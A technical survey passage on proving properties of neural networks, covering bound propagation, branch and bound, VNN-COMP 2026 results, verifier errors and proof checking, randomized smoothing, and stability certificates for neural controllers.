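Suppose the specification requires an output of at most 1.5. Each of the two units has limits 0 and 1, so the interval method gives the output the range [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the specification. The output actually equals |x| and never exceeds 1. It could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but the interval method doesn't track that both units have the same input x. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer, and the bounds often become too wide to be useful.

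Linear bounds keep some of this record. If the input z of a ReLU unit can range from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign, the unit is called stable, and it needs no approximation because it is simply on or off. In the example, the upper bounds are (x + 1)/2 for the first unit and (1 − x)/2 for the second. Their sum is 1, since x cancels, so linear bounds prove the specification at once.

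The lower bound depends on the slopes. With α = 0 for both units, the lower bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 1 for the first and α = 0 for the second, the bound is x, which can be as low as −1. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN, a widely used method, improves the slopes by gradient descent. For deeper networks, α-CROWN substitutes the bounds backwards, layer by layer, until the output is bounded by a linear function a·x + b of the network's inputs. If each input can move by at most ε from a central value x₀, the largest value of that function is a·x₀ + b + ε Σ|aᵢ|.

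### Branch and bound

A tool that cannot prove a property over the whole input set can divide the set and try to prove it on each part. In the example, when x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and the first outputs between 0 and 1, so even the interval method gives the range [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range. One split on the sign of x therefore narrows the computed range from [0, 2] to the exact range, which proves that the output is at most 1.5.

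Linear bounds sometimes require splitting the input region too. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never outputs more than 0.5, but the best upper bound this method gives for x between −1 and 1 is 0.75, so a tool using it could not prove that the output is at most 0.6. After a split at x = 0, the output is zero on the negative half, and linear bounds give an upper bound of exactly 0.5 on the positive half.

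Branch and bound repeats this procedure, discarding every part on which the bounds prove the property and splitting the rest. Splitting on the sign of ReLU units makes the method complete, because there are finitely many sign patterns and the bounds are exact once every unit is stable. In the worst case, each unstable unit doubles the number of parts. A tool can also split the input ranges, which works well for a network with five inputs but badly for one with thousands.

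### What the tools can prove

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared these tools every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consisted of one network, one specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and a tool that ran out of time or answered "unknown" received none. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, regardless of how many instances the benchmark contained.

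In 2026, the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. It had also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists eight teams and 16 main-track benchmarks for that year. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 instances. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

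The 94% is not an estimate of how often verification works in practice, because proposers generally choose networks and time limits that give the tools a chance of succeeding. Nearly a third of the instances also came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights each. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 1,551 instances (46%).

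Results for α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks show how weakly difficulty depends on network size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| VGG-16, image classification | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 18 | 0 |
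| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |

ACAS Xu is the oldest of these problems and the one Reluplex was built around. Each of its 45 networks has 300 ReLU units in six layers, takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs a turn advisory. With only five inputs, a specification can cover a large range of real encounters. In the original experiments, verification took from seconds to days and sometimes did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. In 47 of those instances, the network did not satisfy the property.

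VGG-16 has more than ten thousand times as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes in every pixel. When few inputs vary, most units in a network stay on or stay off, so there is little to approximate. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGG-16, but the tool proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Every input value could vary in those properties, and transformers multiply computed values together, which makes the bounds looser.

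The comparison is not quite fair to the transformers. Their time limit was 100 seconds, compared with an average of 20 minutes for VGG-16, and the benchmark excluded images that simple linear bounds could verify.

Other benchmarks also show that an engineer cannot predict how much computation a proof will need from the size of the network. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solved every instance. A benchmark on the stability of a controller has 275 parameters, yet only two of the 13 tools proved any of its properties. Knowing the function a network computes is not enough either. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks to compute the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

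Some of the input sets are also very small. In the MetaRoom benchmark, an indoor camera may move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Covering one centimetre of movement along a single axis would take about 500 separate proofs.

### Training for provability

Ordinary training does nothing to keep these bounds tight. Certified training computes the bounds while the network is learning and penalises the network when they allow a wrong answer. A current method, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the loss on perturbed images found by an attack and the loss implied by the interval bounds. The resulting networks are easier to verify but less accurate.

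Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks this way for the 2026 competition and tested α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each. The results table reproduced by Ladner and colleagues gives both standard accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the tool proved robustness. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small images in ten classes, one network had a standard accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to two brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, a network with the same design had a standard accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy classify more than 95% of these images correctly.

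A wider network for two steps had a higher standard accuracy, 85.4%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.3%. This does not prove that it was less robust, because the tool ran out of time on 1,433 of its images, compared with 658 for the narrower network. If every unfinished property were true, the certified accuracies would be 74.6% for the wider network and 72.6% for the narrower one. Across all six networks, the tool used about 35 days of computing time on the 2,994 instances it failed to finish within 1,000 seconds.

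A certified accuracy combines two kinds of guarantee. Each worst-case proof covers only the region around one test image, so a new image needs a new proof. The 66.0% is a proportion measured on the test images, so it gives only statistical evidence about unchecked images. If the test images were drawn independently and weren't used to choose the network, the Clopper-Pearson calculation gives 95% confidence that a new image from the same source will have the property with probability at least 65%. The failure probability could therefore be as high as 35%, whereas a code designer would work with one in a million or less.

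Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant K during training is another way to make its properties easier to prove. If two inputs are a distance ε apart, their outputs are at most Kε apart. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the individual layers gives an upper bound on K. For an image decoder with 143,400 parameters, Le and colleagues lowered this bound from 215.6 to 25.5 by adding a penalty to the training loss. The limit they could prove on the worst-case average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 is vacuous. A stronger penalty ruined the picture quality.

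### Errors in the verifiers

A tool's proof can be wrong if the tool has errors. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 penalised 1,135 answers from eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 of them, and its developer attributes many of its invalid counterexamples to a late programming error. NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner had one. The published count combines incorrect results with missing counterexamples, so users cannot tell from it how many properties the tools wrongly declared proved, which is the dangerous kind of error.

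The right answer is usually unknown, so normally only a valid counterexample from another tool reveals a false proof. On the vision transformer benchmark, the winning tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the next best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so nothing in the results would reveal a false proof. ACT's proofs may be correct, but Ladner and colleagues report no independent check, and the tool lost points for ten answers on other benchmarks.

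Two benchmarks test the tools more directly. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. The winner solved 59 of the 60 instances and received its only penalty on the remaining one, while NeuralSAT received eight penalties. The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks built from 100 logical formulas with known answers, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple received 14 penalties there, although its linear bounds are sound in theory.

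Some disagreements come from arithmetic rather than programming errors. Most verifiers analyze the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs, and a property that holds in exact arithmetic can fail in the running program.

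Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the specification's limits, so an accepted counterexample could contradict a correct proof. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed software version. If the output misses the required violation by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program also rounds its numbers, so some borderline cases have no answer that holds for every implementation. A decoder with integer weights, such as the one Yang and colleagues built on a programmable chip, avoids this problem if the verifier models its integer operations exactly.

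*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that attackers could exploit such flaws. It also argues that directly verifying a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms, is close to infeasible. The alternative is to have the verifier output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

For a proof by branch and bound, this record is a tree of splits. Each branch ends with a list of inequalities that add up to a contradiction. In the example with output |x|, the output is x in the branch with x ≥ 0. A counterexample to "at most 1.5" would need x > 1.5, but the input set requires x ≤ 1. Adding x > 1.5 and −x ≥ −1 gives 0 > 0.5, which is impossible. The branch with x ≤ 0 works the same way. The checker only has to confirm that the splits cover every case and that each sum is a contradiction. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*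 (2022), checking requires no division, which makes the arithmetic more stable, and if rounding has led the verifier to a false proof, the check fails and warns the user.

The proof checker needs the same scrutiny. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce such proofs, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. It also presents formal proofs about the new checker, including one of the lemma that justifies adding up inequalities.

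Proofs can be much larger than counterexamples. A counterexample is a single input, but if every true property of a ReLU network had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that proofs take up a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off any optimisation the proof format does not support. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that removing unnecessary steps made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

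Work on proof production extends beyond Marabou. Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT, address it in *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to supply proofs, though its organisers call this a longer-term goal.

### Region proofs for decoders

Some decoders can be verified without these methods, by testing every error pattern the code is meant to correct. Running a decoder that reads only the syndrome on all 41,728 patterns of up to three bit flips is enough to prove or disprove the classical guarantee for the BCH (63,45) code. The same test for the code of length 1,023 that corrects ten errors would take about ten million years on a computer that tested a billion patterns per second.

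A region proof could in principle cover all those patterns together, but bound propagation works poorly on parity checks. If even one bit in a group is undetermined, the group's parity can be 0 or 1. The interval for a syndrome bit therefore stays at [0, 1] until the splits have fixed every bit in that check, and in a long BCH code a check can involve hundreds of bits. Branch and bound would then come close to testing the patterns one by one.

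The algebraic proof for a BCH code avoids enumerating inputs because people designed the code and its decoder to have the structure it relies on. A trained decoder has no comparable structure to reason from. Proof assistants can check algebraic proofs like this one. In 2020, Reynald Affeldt, Jacques Garrigue and Takafumi Saikawa published a library for the proof assistant Coq that covers Hamming, Reed-Solomon and BCH codes. They also used it to extract a verified program for decoding LDPC codes.

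Decoders that receive measured voltages have infinitely many possible inputs, so they need region proofs, but choosing the region is difficult. Suppose the sender transmits +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. The usual region for image classifiers would let each received value differ from the transmitted value by up to r. If r is below 1, the proof is trivial, because no value changes sign and the receiver could read off the bits without any code. If r is 1 or more, the proof is impossible, because every value could become zero and no decoder could tell which codeword was sent.

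The ball from the minimum-distance argument is a better region. Two codewords of the BCH (63,45) code differ in at least seven positions, so their signals are at least 2√7 apart. A decoder that picks the nearest codeword corrects any noise vector shorter than √7, or about 2.65. For a neural decoder with the symmetry described earlier, a verifier would only have to prove the same property around the all-zero codeword to cover every codeword.

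Even a proof covering the whole ball of radius 2.65 would give a weak bound on the failure probability. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 in each position, the noise vector is longer than 2.65 with probability about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. A bounded-distance decoder that looks only at the signs fails when four or more signs are wrong, which has probability about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Most of the noise vectors outside the ball consist of many small disturbances that are harmless to the code, so a useful region would have to include them.

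The classical specification, that the decoder succeeds whenever at most three signs are wrong, does not work for a neural decoder either, because even an ideal decoder that uses the voltages violates it. Suppose another codeword differs from the sent one in seven positions. The sender transmits +1 in all seven, and the receiver measures −1 in three of them and 0.1 in the other four. The other codeword is closer to these measurements and therefore more likely, so the ideal decoder is right to choose it.

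Le and colleagues have produced a region proof for a different kind of neural decoder. Their system, based on the DeepJSCC design, turns an image directly into radio signals, and a second network reconstructs the image from what arrives. The specification limits the average absolute error of the pixels, since there is no codeword to decode correctly or incorrectly. The two-unit network from the example above can compute the absolute value of each error r, because ReLU(r) + ReLU(−r) = |r|. Le and colleagues describe their work as the first bound-propagation framework for this decoder.

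Le and colleagues improved the proofs by describing the channel more precisely. After fading, the receiver may misjudge the signal's phase, which rotates all the received symbols by the same unknown angle. Treating each symbol as if it could rotate separately gives a region far larger than the real one, so they added a layer to the network that computes all the rotated symbols from two shared numbers. For the largest decoder, this lowered the median proven error from 0.46 to 0.27. With phase errors of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases proved safe rose from 19 to 192.

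In a test with two real radios and one image from each of ten classes, the largest observed error was 0.082, within the proven limit of 0.128. That limit holds only if the radios behave as the specification assumes. Le and colleagues set the phase limit at the 99th percentile of their measurements, so about 1% of the measured phase errors exceeded it.

The noise limits leave a bigger gap in the guarantee. Le and colleagues give the example of a region that extends three standard deviations in each direction, which covers 99.7% of the noise on one received value. Their largest decoder receives 512 values. If the noise on each is independent, all 512 stay within the limits only about 25% of the time, so the proof does not apply to about 75% of transmissions. Covering all but one transmission in a billion would take about seven standard deviations, which would loosen the proven error limit.

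## Randomized smoothing: guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer, without analysing the classifier's weights. The engineer replaces the classifier with a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the old classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee covers the new classifier and assumes nothing about the old one, which can be as large as the engineer can run.

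Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees of this kind before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the strongest possible one. Let f be any classifier, and let the noise in each input value be Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f returns most often for noisy copies of the input x. If that class has probability at least p, with p above 1/2, then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

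R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 give a certified radius of 0.64. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On images with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 allows a change of 255 brightness steps in one pixel, 25 steps in each of 100 pixels, or 8 steps in each of 1,000.

### Why a small shift cannot change the vote

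When an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how much f's votes can change. The proof uses the worst case, which is the classifier whose top class loses the most votes after the move, among all classifiers that give that class probability p at x.

The worst classifier withholds the top class from the points whose probability density increases by the largest factor when the cloud moves. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, this factor depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move. By an argument like the Neyman-Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst classifier therefore splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x, because that leaves a share p of the cloud on the near side. Moving the cloud's center a distance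 r toward the boundary reduces the distance between them to σ · Φ⁻¹(p) − r. The top class keeps more than half the votes as long as this distance is positive, which means r < R.

The formula cannot be improved without more information about f, because for any move longer than R, some classifier with a flat boundary has the same p but changes its answer.

### What 100,000 samples can prove

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class, then count how often f returns it on 100,000 fresh copies. A Clopper-Pearson calculation turns the count into a lower bound on p. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at confidence 1 − α is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, this gives the largest radius that n samples can ever certify:

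| Samples, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take 24 million samples, and 6σ would take 7 billion. Extra samples help even less if some copies disagree. With 99% agreement, 100,000 samples certify a radius of 2.29σ, and unlimited samples would certify 2.33σ. With 60% agreement, 100,000 samples certify only 0.24σ.

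By contrast, lowering the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion only reduces the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. The statistics are also safer than in an ordinary reliability test, because the samples come from the engineer's own random number generator. Their distribution cannot shift in use, and the certificate is valid for any input, however unusual.

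### Certified radius and minimum distance

Smoothing and error-correcting codes both guarantee the same answer everywhere within a ball around a point, so balls with different answers cannot overlap. If two images a distance D apart are assigned different classes, their certified radii therefore add up to at most D.

The designer of a code chooses codewords that lie far apart, so one radius, known in advance, protects them all. Because the designer of an image classifier cannot choose where the images lie, the engineer must estimate a new radius for each input. If the procedure cannot show that any class has more than half the votes, it abstains and gives no guarantee for that input.

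For the 3-bit repetition code, the radius guaranteed by smoothing equals half the minimum distance. Suppose the sender transmits +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and the decoder adds the three received values and outputs 0 if the sum is positive. The two signals are 3.46 apart, so half the minimum distance is 1.73. If the engineer smooths the decoder with σ = 0.5, the added noise changes the answer with probability 0.00027, and the formula also gives a radius of 1.73. The radii match because the decoder has a flat boundary, which is the worst case in the proof. An estimate from 100,000 samples would typically be about 1.65. With σ = 0.25, all the samples would agree, but the estimate would be only 0.95 because the largest radius that 100,000 samples can establish is 3.81σ.

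Smoothing does much worse on a stronger code. For the BCH (63,45) code, half the minimum distance between signals is 2.65. Certifying a radius that large from 100,000 samples would need σ of at least 0.69, even if all the samples agreed. Noise that strong flips the signs of nearly five of the 63 values on average, and even an ideal decoder would fail far too often for all the samples to agree.

### The cost in accuracy

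The guarantee does not apply to the original classifier f, which may still change its answer after a tiny change to the input. A user who wants the protection has to run the vote for every prediction. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds per image to predict with 100 noisy copies. The smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close, or on 1% with 10,000 copies. Certifying a radius with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds per image. An attacker can also force the classifier to abstain by moving an input to where the vote is nearly even.

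More noise allows a larger guaranteed radius but hides more of the image's content. In the same experiments, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

In practice, the original classifier also needs to work on noisy images, although the theorem does not require it. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing with σ = 0.5 on ImageNet in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. The smoothed classifier was right and had a positive certified radius on 56.5% of the test images when the network was trained on noisy images, compared with 0.4% when it was trained only on clean images.

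Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and co-authors introduced in 2020, avoids this retraining by removing the noise before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. Since the theorem holds for any f, it also holds for a denoiser followed by a classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise, as the denoiser. Diffusion models normally generate an image in many small denoising steps, but a single step worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suspect that further steps destroy information because each adds some new noise.

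Their system had 857 million parameters, six times as many as VGG-16, and needed no new training. The table gives certified accuracies on ImageNet in percent, with ordinary accuracy in brackets:

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best specially trained networks by 2022 | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 57.0 | 71.1 (82.8) |
| 1.0 | 37 (57) | 44.6 | 54.3 (77.1) |
| 2.0 | 19 (57) | 30.4 | 29.5 (60.0) |
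| 3.0 | 12 (44) | 23.4 | 13.1 (60.0) |

The denoiser helped most at small radii. At a radius of 3, specially trained networks were still well ahead.

### Changes spread over every pixel

The region proofs in the previous section usually cover changes of a fixed amount to every pixel value. Smoothing handles such changes badly in high dimensions because changing each of d values by c moves the input a distance of c√d. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so changing each by just two of 255 brightness steps moves it by 3.04. To certify that distance with 100,000 samples, σ must be at least 0.8, or 80% of the full brightness range, and for eight steps it must be more than three times the full range.

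Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum et al., 2020) proves that any noise distribution that protects all classifiers against such changes needs a variance that grows in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so other noise in the class can improve the radius only by a constant factor.

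These barriers do not apply to verifiers that read the network's weights. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar limit for methods that use only the counts of class labels under noise. A method that uses more information about f might avoid this limit.

The barrier is less severe for small images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by two steps moves the image by 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of these images at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 91.2%. The network that α,β-CROWN verified for two-step changes had nearly the same certified accuracy, 66.0%, but an ordinary accuracy of only 83.5%. Smoothing thus lost less accuracy, though extra training data helped and each certificate has a small chance of being false. Changing each value by eight steps moves the image by 1.74, and verification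 then does at least as well as smoothing. It certified 35.5% of the images, while smoothing had already fallen to that percentage at a radius of 1.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a 2021 bound in which the radius contains a factor of 1/√d even for ordinary distance. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, another factor in the bound grows like √d and cancels it, leaving a limit of about 5σ on the radius in high dimensions.

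### Accuracy and validity since 2025

According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), denoisers misestimate the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. The paper reports that correcting for this gives the best certified accuracy so far for diffusion-denoised smoothing.

Lin and colleagues compared methods that do not use diffusion denoisers, all with σ = 0.5. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the best sampling method was UCAN (2025), with 58.9% certified accuracy. Plain smoothing reached 45.4%, and both are below the 71.1% reported in 2022. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1, UCAN's listed accuracy was 74.0%, more than twice that of Carlini and colleagues. However, the radii may not be comparable, because UCAN uses asymmetric noise, which is stronger in some directions and so naturally protects an ellipsoid instead of a ball.

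Lin and colleagues' own method has even higher figures, but they are not valid guarantees for the smoothed classifier. The method replaces the noisy runs with samples from an approximation that treats most of the network as linear near the input. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, they report 85.4% certified accuracy at radius 0, whereas direct sampling of a network trained the same way gave 8.4%. The confidence calculation covers the sampling error but not the much larger error of the approximation.

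Mistakes can also enter through the statistics. A sharper version of the theorem uses the probability q of the second most common class:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)]

With p = 0.45 and q = 0.05, this gives a radius of 0.76σ, whereas the simpler formula gives none. But the second most common class is unknown, so the engineer must bound the probabilities of all the classes at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that some earlier work divided the permitted error probability incorrectly among these bounds, so its stated confidence was unjustified. Their method groups rare classes together, so it needs fewer bounds and the radius shrinks less.

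### Cheaper certificates

A tester can save samples by stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient. This requires confidence bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a 2024 method of this kind by Václav Voráček cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 45.6%, about the same as with the full number of samples.

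Another option is to accept a smaller radius. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived an approximate rule for classifiers that usually give the same label when noise is added. At 99.9% confidence, n samples give about 1 − 5.4/√n of the average radius that unlimited samples would give. They tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, by adding noise to the image and having a second model label each answer harmful or harmless. The average radius with 100 samples was about half the radius with 10,000. Certification on four graphics processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 samples and 38 seconds with 1,000.

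*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) eliminates sampling during use by training a second network to predict the vote's outcome from the clean image. Conformal calibration then determines how much to subtract from the predicted probability before computing the radius. One run of this network replaces 10,000 noisy runs, and on four image datasets its certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of that achieved by sampling. The computation saved exceeds the computation spent on preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

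The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. In the main results, both methods may fail with probability up to 25%, compared with 0.1% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. For the trained network, that probability is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration set, so false bounds could be concentrated among the images that receive certificates. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in the inputs may require recalibration. An attacker can cause such a shift, since altered images need not resemble the calibration images. The sampled certificate avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for each input separately.

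## Neural controllers: proving stability and safety

A controller's actions affect its later measurements, so stability and safety depend on what happens over thousands of steps. A proof about the network alone can bound its error at one step, but that is not enough to prove either property.

Consider a machine with one state. Let x be its distance from the target, u the controller's action, and x′ = 2x + u the next state. Without control, the deviation doubles at every step, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after ten steps. The action u = −1.5x would make the deviation halve instead. A network trained to imitate this rule outputs −1.5x + e(x), where e(x) is its error. The closed loop, meaning the machine and controller together, is then

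x′ = 0.5x + e(x)

A verifier can bound e(x) from the network's weights. An engineer also needs the equation for the machine's dynamics to prove that the machine reaches its target.

### Guaranteed margins for linear controllers

Control engineers had guarantees for whole feedback loops long before neural controllers. The best-known example is the linear-quadratic regulator, which dates from around 1960. It applies to machines with linear equations and exact measurements of every state, and it minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort over time. With one actuator, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable if the actuator is more than half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit. The loop also tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. These margins hold for a controller that acts continuously and shrink if it acts only at intervals.

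The strength margin takes a few lines to prove for a system with one state. Let the deviation x change at the rate dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control action, and let the cost be qx² + ru² added up over time. The action that minimizes the cost is u = −kx, with k = 1 + √(1 + q/r). If the actuator is m times as strong as modelled, the rate becomes (1 − mk)x, so the deviation shrinks whenever mk is above 1. Since k is at least 2 for any weights q and r, this holds for any m above 1/2.

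In most machines, engineers cannot measure every state, so they estimate the missing ones from noisy measurements, usually with a Kalman filter. John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* has the abstract "There are none." It shows that the regulator's guarantee no longer holds when the regulator relies on the filter's estimates, even though each is optimal for its own task. Doyle proves this with an example that has two states, only one of which the controller measures. With the cost weight and the noise level both set to 60 in his formulas, the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% stronger than modelled, and larger settings reduce the margin further.

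No comparable theorem gives trained networks a margin, so each neural controller needs its own proof.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachable sets

A Lyapunov function assigns a number V(x) to every state x, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. For a loop with next state f(x) and its equilibrium at 0, it must satisfy

V(0) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x

V(f(x)) < V(x) for every other x

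If the machine's state x changes continuously at the rate dx/dt = f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V. When V is continuous and the state stays in a bounded region where the conditions hold, the state converges to the equilibrium.

All the conditions are necessary for this argument. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false certificate, using the uncontrolled machine x′ = 2x and the function V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5. This V is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts between −0.5 and 0.5, except at 0. From x = 0.1 to x = 0.2, it falls from 3.18 to 3.14. V falls even though the machine is moving away from its target at 0, because V has a peak there instead of a minimum.

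The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. Checking the conditions on a box of states does not prove that the whole box belongs to this region, because the machine may leave the box while V is still falling. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses a standard remedy. Let c be the lowest value of V at any state outside the box that the machine could reach from inside in one step. If the machine is in the box and V is below c, the next state has a lower V, so it is also in the box. The states in the box with V(x) < c therefore belong to the region of attraction.

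A barrier function proves safety without proving convergence. In one common form, it must satisfy

B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state

B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state

B(f(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0

The machine then starts with B at or above zero and can never reach an unsafe state. In the one-state loop, suppose the machine starts within 1 of its target and any greater distance is unsafe. Then B(x) = 1 − x² works as long as |e(x)| is at most 0.5, since the next deviation is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Detailleur and colleagues add a condition of this kind to the search for V. This rules out the false certificate above, because x′ = 2x eventually leaves any bounded interval around 0.

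The reachable set Rₖ is the set of states that the machine can be in after k steps. R₀ is the set of starting states, and Rₖ₊₁ consists of f(x) for every x in Rₖ. The machine is safe for k steps if none of the sets from R₀ to Rₖ contains an unsafe state. Tools usually cannot compute these sets exactly for a neural controller, so they compute larger sets that are certain to contain them.

### Why the equilibrium needs its own argument

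In the one-state loop with V = x², the decrease condition holds if |e(x)| is below 0.5|x|, so the permitted error shrinks to zero at the target. If a verifier can prove only a constant limit, |e(x)| ≤ ε, the next deviation is at most 0.5|x| + ε, which is smaller than |x| only while |x| is above 2ε. Applying this bound repeatedly proves only that the deviation falls towards 2ε. The constant limit cannot prove more, because the machine settles at 2ε if the error is always exactly ε.

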